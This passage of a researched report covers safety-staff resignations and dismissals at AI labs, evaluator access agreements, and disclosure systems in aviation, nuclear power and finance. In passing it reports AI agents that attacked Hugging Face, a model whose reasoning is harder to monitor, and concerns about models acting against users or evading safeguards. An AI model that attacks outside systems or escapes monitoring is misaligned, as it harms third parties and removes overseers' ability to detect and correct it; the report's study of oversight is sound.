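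Company executives were more optimistic. They argued that safety and capability did not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually followed their users' intentions better, though the consequences could be worse when they did not. They also hoped that such models would help make later ones safe. Yet two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing to build AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. He therefore disagreed with Coxon less than the public argument suggested, and mostly about whether to keep working in the meantime.

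### David Robinson

A few weeks after Coxon, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to establish, before anyone built more capable models, that they would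 behave safely when nobody was watching.

His most specific evidence was that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of preventing financial collapses. This evidence is limited, because one person doesn't know everyone's career history at a large company, but OpenAI could easily correct it if it were wrong. OpenAI replied, in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* and The Indian Express, that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. Those measures may well help, but they don't address the lack of expertise he described.

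Robinson also wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He did not publicly identify a launch in which it had skipped a required test, so readers had to rely on his judgment of the company's general standard of care. The financial cost to him of resigning is not publicly known. He left during a turbulent period for OpenAI's safety staff, in which the company also dismissed three researchers.

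Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". In 2024 Achiam had been the most detailed critic of the "Right to Warn" letter, because he feared that safety staff would publish company secrets. Robinson had criticised OpenAI severely without publishing any secrets. Achiam added that safety practices which had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

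Others disagreed about how much of the old approach to abandon. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted having helped popularise iterative deployment, because he thought companies had treated the term as permission to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the practice had been a great success, and that if further scaling was too dangerous, the company would have learned this through deployment. Releasing a product can reveal problems that nobody could have found otherwise, but that doesn't justify releasing it with known flaws, which was Brundage's main complaint. The Hugging Face attack also limits roon's defence, since it came from internal testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

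Mowshowitz thought Robinson had not gone far enough. He believed the methods of aviation and nuclear safety would be a great improvement at current capability levels but would not control a superintelligence. Robinson seems to have partly accepted this, since he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment was a scientific problem nobody yet knew how to solve.

### New facts and insiders' judgments

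Most of these statements were judgments by people with relevant experience. A few contained factual claims that the companies or outside investigators could check, as the table shows.

| Speaker | Statement | Kind of statement | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Values often fail to govern actions | General observation, with no example | Specific decisions, which he did not name |
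| Hitzig | Advertising may change how ChatGPT treats its users | Prediction | Later changes to the product |
| Coxon | Anthropic had not compromised safety to beat competitors, as far as he saw | First-hand but limited observation | Records of tests and launch decisions |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Factual claim by the person in charge of the work | A detailed plan, if Anthropic has one |
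| Hubinger | The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | Personal estimate | Nothing available in time to be useful |
| Marks | Senior staff are more worried than junior staff | Observation about colleagues | An anonymous survey by seniority |
| Robinson | He met no colleagues with experience in other safety-critical industries | First-hand but limited observation | OpenAI's staffing records |

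None of these statements revealed as much as William Saunders's 2024 claim about weak security at OpenAI. The facts that best supported the warnings came from Hugging Face, the companies' own reports and outside investigators.

Insiders' judgments still have some value. Someone who has written 12 safety reports should be better than an outsider at recognising a rushed one. It is also harder for a company to dismiss its own head of alignment science as uninformed than to dismiss an outside critic. But insiders share colleagues and assumptions, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, so six who agree do not provide six independent pieces of evidence.

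### Freedom to criticise without a whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws would have done little for the four people who resigned, because a post on X or an essay in The Atlantic would not normally qualify for protection. They had also already left their jobs, so they could not be fired for speaking. They relied mostly on opinions and public information, so they did not need legal permission to disclose secrets.

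The researchers needed contracts that left them free to criticise their former employers. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, Robinson and Hitzig would have had to choose between speaking and protecting their vested equity, and Coxon, if he had signed, could not have criticised OpenAI from his new job. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their standard non-disparagement clauses in 2024, which probably did more to enable the public resignations of 2026 than any statute passed in between.

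They also needed enough money to leave and some confidence that they could find another job or manage without one. A well-paid researcher in the field's most sought-after speciality is more likely to have both than a contractor or someone on a work visa.

Hubinger and Marks were in a weaker legal position than the people who had left. Anthropic could probably have dismissed them for their posts, since neither was reporting a crime to the authorities. California's rule on employees' political activity might have given them an argument against dismissal, but their freedom to post depended largely on Anthropic's tolerance. It is to Anthropic's credit that two of its team leaders felt able to write so bluntly shortly before a planned stock-market listing, but employees at other companies cannot count on the same treatment.

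A researcher who had seen the agents' messages in late May and wanted to publish them would have needed much more protection. The messages were confidential, and for most of that time the agents had not yet attacked another company. None of the four who resigned tried to publish anything comparable. Their example therefore shows that insiders can now express alarm fairly freely, but it gives little indication of whether they can safely disclose the evidence for it.

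### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified on 5 October at the New York City Council's hearing on its AI bills, at the request of the speaker, Julie Menin. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo testified remotely. The Business Times quotes Coxon as saying "we do not know how to control any AI system yet". He thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the council's proposals, might help in the short term but would not be enough. He asked for a slowdown in developing frontier models, which a city has little power to impose.

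His statement about control is too sweeping if taken literally, because companies control most of their systems well enough to sell them to millions of people. It is easier to defend as a claim about reliability, since Marks had said much the same about alignment and the summer's attacks had shown how testing could go wrong.

The companies also had to answer in public at the hearing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Meta sent one too. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while the other three sent policy staff. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes xAI, did not comply with its subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

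## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff, 2024 to 2026

Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI dismissed at least six people who had worked on safety or objected to one of its products. In each case the stated or reported reason was misconduct, and five of the six have publicly disputed it. Unlike Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, they did not choose to leave, so laws against retaliation could in principle apply to them.

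### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024 for "allegedly leaking information", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Both had worked on the Superalignment team with William Saunders and Jan Leike.

Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to dismiss him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds this credible. Saunders's later testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's models suggests that Aschenbrenner had good reason to worry about security, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

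Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the motive, the law in 2024 may not have protected him. Weak security at an AI company did not clearly break any law, so a complaint about it to the board might not have counted as a protected disclosure. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover such a complaint if the weakness could let someone steal advanced AI, but it would not cover sending a document to outside researchers.

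Much less is public about Izmailov's case, including what he allegedly leaked and to whom.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The company based the dismissal on a finding of discrimination, which she denies.

The evidence behind that finding is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether it was sound or whether her opposition to the product influenced the decision. Even a sound finding wouldn't rule out that influence, since a company can have a valid complaint about someone it also finds inconvenient. Her opposition alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because executives often disagree about products.

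California's main whistleblower statute would protect her objection only if she had reasonable cause to believe that adult mode would break a law, such as one protecting children from sexual material. Believing that it was unwise or harmful would not be enough.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The dismissals of October 2026 arose from OpenAI's dealings with outside researchers that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR examine internal records of the incident. The team was two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs.

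OpenAI first gave the team two days on site, then invited it back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than people. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The inquiry still revealed the scale of the attack, but the team couldn't check everything itself in six days.

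The limits on METR's access caused arguments inside OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI then made him its technical point of contact for the inquiry.

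METR and Redwood also took part in a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

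### Why model design was both a safety issue and a secret

Korbak and his colleague Mikita Balesni specialized in monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Investigators can search this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Much of what is known about the Hugging Face attack comes from the agents' written reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*.

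OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, can do more of its reasoning without producing text. A conventional language model passes information through a series of layers once for each word or word fragment it produces. Astra first passes some of that information back through earlier layers, which seems to make the model more capable but leaves less text to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder for people to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of Astra's computation was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

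Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the proposal with Greenblatt.

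On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused, but OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the information.

### The phone checks and the dismissals

In September OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

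A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Free Press Journal gives the date as 1 October. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had mishandled, and that they were given different reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
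- Balesni, who had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.
- Wang, who had helped lead the campaign to slow frontier AI development, says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email.

Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting and that the IT department did not remove that access when she later asked. Because her phone displayed the executive's messages alongside her own, she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason it gave Wang harder to understand.

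Because the messages disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers could use them to show whether there had been a leak. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. That may be right for private conversations, but a company could reasonably want a record of discussions between its staff and an outside investigator.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

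On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denied being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes them as saying they did not believe they had engaged with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs".

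Their main recommendations were that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside safety assessors in the company, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked the company to set clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", and to circulate the letter among its staff.

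OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that all AI companies, including itself, needed to commit to preserving monitoring. OpenAI told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated its policies more than once.

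| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason for the dismissals | Korbak used it with Greenblatt; he calls disappearing messages good security practice | Use agreed; the text of any written rule is not public |
| Sharing confidential information | They mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company | Disputed; the information has not been identified |
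| The executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang opened one message by mistake and reported it | Access agreed; its part in her dismissal is unclear |
| The Information's source | OpenAI investigated a suspected leak | They were not the source; Greenblatt also denies it | Unknown |
| Motive | Breach of trust, not safety concerns | Balesni and Korbak blame their safety work | Disputed |

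Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers appealed to working norms and OpenAI cited policies. If managers had tolerated informal contact with outside researchers for months, someone could have followed normal practice and still broken a written rule. The dismissals would then look harsh, but that alone would not show that OpenAI wanted to punish criticism.

OpenAI has publicly accused three people of a serious breach without saying what they did. Companies normally keep personnel evidence private, and publishing it might expose OpenAI to a defamation claim or reveal more about its model designs. But OpenAI could at least describe the rules it says they broke without revealing any secrets.

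### Whether whistleblower law protected them

Whistleblower law probably does not protect anything the three told METR or Greenblatt. Before the researchers gave their accounts, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably should not be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

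Their argument is stronger for what they said inside OpenAI. Balesni had discussed his proposal with a senior executive, and Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor agents. California law probably covers the recipients of some of these conversations.

It is less clear that they reported the kind of problem the law covers. Nothing public shows that any of the three alleged a breach of law, so they would probably have to rely on SB 53's protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. A warning that a particular model could evade its monitors and attack a power grid might qualify, but a proposal for every company to avoid certain designs looks more like policy advice.

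OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than California law. It would cover much of what the researchers said internally, but it may not give them a right they could enforce in court.

If the three could show that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The company would have to show what its rules said, what each person had done, and how it had treated others who did the same; a public statement about "clear policies" would not be enough.

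The security team had also questioned other employees, and how OpenAI treated them would be particularly useful evidence. OpenAI's explanation would look like a pretext if it kept people who had used Signal in the same way but had not criticised the company, whereas its case would be much stronger if it dismissed the three for serious misconduct that nobody else had committed.

Some public evidence suggests that OpenAI did not dismiss people for criticism alone. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that, according to the three researchers' letter, nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter calling for tools to slow AI development. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

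OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates on the same day, gave them different reasons and put none of the reasons in writing. All three had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning visible. These facts are grounds for suspicion but do not establish a motive. A real leak investigation that led to a mistaken or excessive decision could also explain them. Balesni later said part of him hoped this was what had happened, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

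None of the three is publicly known to have sued. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the dismissals looked like "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, but no answer from OpenAI has become public. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity rather than the dismissals.

### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

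Ordinary confidentiality rules depend on employees knowing who is an insider. This is harder with outside evaluators, who need confidential information to do useful work but are employed by someone else. An engineer may mislead them about a model if she answers their questions too cautiously, or reveal something the company never meant to share if she answers fully.

Greenblatt was an outside campaigner with a proposal about model design, an investigator for METR, and later a suspected source of a leak. Korbak might have needed to explain part of OpenAI's monitoring to him for the investigation, while Balesni might have been free to discuss only a version of the proposal without company secrets. Someone who spoke to Greenblatt about both subjects could easily have lost track of which permission applied.

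Koch, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. The criticism is fair if the dismissed staff shared what their jobs required. But inviting an evaluator to see some information does not authorise every employee to share everything, and nobody outside the dispute knows what they shared.

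Written rules could settle much of this in advance by setting out which staff may speak to an evaluator, what subjects they may discuss, which messaging systems they may use and how long they must keep the messages. They should also name someone who can quickly answer questions about doubtful cases, and specify whether an employee who relies on that answer is protected from punishment. With such rules, Korbak or OpenAI could have cited a written provision to show whether his conduct was allowed.

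Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to offices, internal tools and systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with them except in listed categories. An engineer can follow a list of exceptions more easily than a general instruction to protect sensitive information. But the list includes model architectures, the subject at the centre of the OpenAI dispute. Evaluators who cannot learn about a model's architecture may struggle to judge whether a new design will make the model harder to monitor.

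Rules on contact also cannot settle what an employee should do when the permitted channel fails. An engineer who believes her company is hiding test results from an evaluator may be allowed to discuss only the results the company has supplied. Under current law, she would be safer reporting suspected lawbreaking to the attorney general than giving the evaluator the missing results, even if the evaluator would understand them better.

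### Contracts with outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. So OpenAI did not use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, which Korbak and Balesni had feared it would do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees. But the agreements gave assessors much less freedom than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had endorsed in September.

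The most important limit for potential whistleblowers is in Apollo's agreement, under which OpenAI approves in advance the employees Apollo may speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thought OpenAI had given Apollo incomplete records therefore could not discuss this with Apollo in confidence.

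OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there are no industry standards yet for these arrangements. One advantage of a list of approved staff is that the people on it know they are allowed to talk. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that employees help assessors find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can see the company's internal Slack messages. If OpenAI chooses who speaks, assessors are less likely to hear about a problem its managers have missed or want to hide.

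Assessors are also limited in what they may publish. Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

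Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week review starting in early December. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious omission because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive an unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

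These contracts partly meet the letter's first recommendation. They also set fixed procedures that remove some of the uncertainty about contact, but no general rules for staff who work with other outside safety organisations have become public. Korbak called Altman's earlier statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as valuable voluntary work but agreed that they fell short of what Altman had offered.

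The dispute over access continued into December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo's public complaint is a good sign that its contract lets it criticise OpenAI, but it also suggests that assessors cannot yet get the access they think they need.

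### Evidence for and against a chilling effect

The most direct evidence of a chilling effect comes from the dismissed researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang said she worried that employees would be too frightened to tell assessors what was happening. Both researchers are well placed to hear from people at OpenAI, but they are also parties to the dispute. Nobody has published a count or survey of employees with these fears.

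Some former employees saw a pattern. Girish Sastry said that OpenAI had repeatedly given vague explanations and waited for people to forget. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Mowshowitz noted that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals in the first days after the letter. Their silence could reflect fear, or a reluctance to discuss colleagues' employment, especially when the facts were confidential.

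OpenAI says that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day. It told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and would be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. These statements matter less than what employees observe. Joshua Achiam publicly agreed with Robinson that autumn, which is better evidence that at least one employee still felt able to criticise the company's safety practices. But criticising an approach in public is very different from telling an outside assessor about a confidential test.

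The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI had no bad motive. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished dissent would have strong reasons to deny it, so the remaining staff cannot tell from a denial whether OpenAI did. They know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. A cautious employee might therefore avoid conversations that OpenAI would have permitted.

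Better evidence should be possible in 2027. OpenAI could publish an anonymous staff survey and the number of safety reports it received before and after October. Transluce plans to disclose which of its requests for access OpenAI declined, and Apollo can explain how limits on its work affected its conclusions. Their reports may show how freely approved employees could speak, but probably not how many others stayed away.

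## What disclosure rules did in aviation, nuclear power and finance

Nobody can yet measure whether disclosure rules make AI safer, because the rules are new and the companies publish almost no figures. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have had such rules for decades. In those industries, reports did the most good when they reached someone outside the reporter's chain of command and when someone had the power to get the problem fixed. The evidence that the rules caused later improvements is mostly modest, and AI companies differ from these industries in important ways.

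### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

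The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. A pilot who had flown too low had little reason to tell the agency that could suspend her licence. The airline pilots' union said reports could not go to the FAA and suggested sending them to NASA, the space agency, which studied human error and could not punish pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA accepted that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. The FAA agreed to pay for a system that NASA would run, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

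A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form with a strip at the top for their name. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, keeps no copy and deletes anything that could identify the people involved. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names intact.

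The receipt is valuable because it can protect the reporter from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they meet the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
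- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

This encourages people to admit honest mistakes without excusing recklessness. Unlike whistleblower law, the immunity protects people from the regulator, and only confidentiality protects them from their employer. The FAA says nobody has breached that confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

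ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, then recovered to 106,087 in 2023. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA saw the 2023 surge as a good sign, though much of it was probably a recovery from the pandemic, when far fewer planes were flying.

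Some fixes are easy to trace. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Larger changes had several causes. NASA says its reports contributed considerably to the 1981 Sterile Cockpit Rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight. It says they also played a role in the origins of the system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision.

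NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented by the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is "unknowable". Flying became much safer after the system began in 1976, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, and there was no comparable group of American airlines without the system. The best evidence for ASRS is that individual reports can be traced to particular repairs.

Reports to ASRS may also fail to lead to a fix, because ASRS cannot order anyone to act. In March 2026 an airliner hit a fire truck on a runway at LaGuardia airport in New York, killing two pilots. *Please do something* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026) found at least a dozen reports of hazards at the airport from the two years before the crash. In one, from July 2024, a co-pilot said controllers had cleared the plane to cross a runway while another aircraft was landing on it. Regulators had not necessarily verified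 these reports, and similar ones come from busy airports around the country, so they seem more predictive in hindsight than they did at the time. It is unclear what, if anything, the FAA changed in response.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

ASRS mainly collects reports of incidents from aircraft in use. It helped little with a design flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, which caused crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor was giving false readings.

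According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing engineers had asked by June 2016 what a faulty sensor would do to the plane's flight-control software and whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. Colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or failed to deal with them properly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had found that reacting too slowly to the software could be catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding because it believed the rules did not require it to.

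The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees whom it had authorised to check designs on its behalf. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 members of the organisation that did this work. Boeing's chief executive later emphasised that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but 39% said they had experienced it. Teaching staff how to report pressure is not enough to free them from it. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that the authorised employees had several times failed to give the FAA important information.

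Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, raised concerns internally more forcefully. In June 2018 he wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering quality. He later recommended halting production, but Boeing increased it. Pierson retired early, and also took his warnings to the company's general counsel, chief executive and board. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with him, and did so only after pressure from Congress.

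The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. Although Boeing ignored a well-placed insider, his case does not show that listening to him would have prevented the crashes. The questions the engineers raised in 2016 are much stronger evidence that acting on internal concerns could have prevented them.

Federal whistleblower law had protected airline employees for years. In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress passed a law extending that protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The new law also required the FAA to make manufacturers set up confidential reporting systems, according to *Division V*, a document from Senator Cantwell's office.

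Three years later, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which drew on more than 250 interviews at Boeing, found that trust was still poor. Employees doubted that the company's Speak Up channel was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers sometimes had to investigate reports from their own part of the company, and people who made reports did not always hear the outcome. Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against the staff who did checks for the FAA, but managers could still do so through pay or furlough order. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

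### Millstone and the power to keep a reactor shut

In nuclear power, the safety regulator itself punishes retaliation. An employee fired for raising a concern can seek a remedy through the Department of Labor. Her employer has also broken the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine the company or act against its licence.

These powers did not prevent a long failure at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut run by Northeast Utilities. An engineer, George Galatis, had warned for years that the company was moving used fuel into a storage pool sooner after shutdown than its licence allowed. In its October 1996 review, the NRC (1996) blamed the work environment and management for the plant's continuing problems in handling employees' concerns. A State of Connecticut council blamed both the company and the NRC for failing to respond to employees in time.

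By then all three reactors were shut, and Northeast Utilities needed the NRC's permission to restart them (NRC, 1997). In August 1996 the NRC had ordered an independent check of the plant's design. On 24 October it also required the company, before restarting any reactor, to submit a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and making sure employees could raise them without fear of retaliation.

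The company also had to hire outsiders with no previous direct involvement with Millstone to oversee the plan, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications. They surveyed employees, audited investigations into alleged discrimination and sent their findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. William Saunders later proposed similar simultaneous reporting for AI companies.

In May 1998 the Commission agreed that conditions for employees had improved enough to support restarting one reactor, according to the NRC (1999). The outside firm, Little Harbor Consultants, had to continue its oversight. The following year a commissioner voted to lift the order, citing seven months in which the company had sustained the improvement with little help from the consultants.

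This condition was powerful because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Each month that staff remained afraid could cost the company a month's revenue, far more than California's civil penalty for retaliating against AI staff.

Millstone is good evidence that a regulator can force a company to change how it treats people who raise concerns, but much weaker evidence that the change made the reactors safer, because the company was correcting design problems at the same time. The company also had an unusually strong reason to behave well while the order lasted. In The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), an executive of the plant's later owner said that every nuclear plant had a programme for reporting concerns outside the management chain, and that staff could also go directly to the NRC. Although this is the company's own account,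 the channels it describes are more than most AI employees have.

### What the financial studies measured

Finance offers larger samples because thousands of companies are listed and their frauds and lawsuits leave public records. One study examines internal hotlines, another examines the people who expose fraud, and a third looks at rewards.

The study that AIWI cites in support of hotlines is Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which covers nearly two million internal reports. Stubben and Welch used records from NAVEX, which also provides Anthropic's hotline, to compare how much each company's staff used the system with the company's later legal troubles. Companies where use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

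Because the study looks at later lawsuits, it is less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports, but good management could still explain both results. The study also cannot show what happens when a company introduces a hotline, because all the companies had one.

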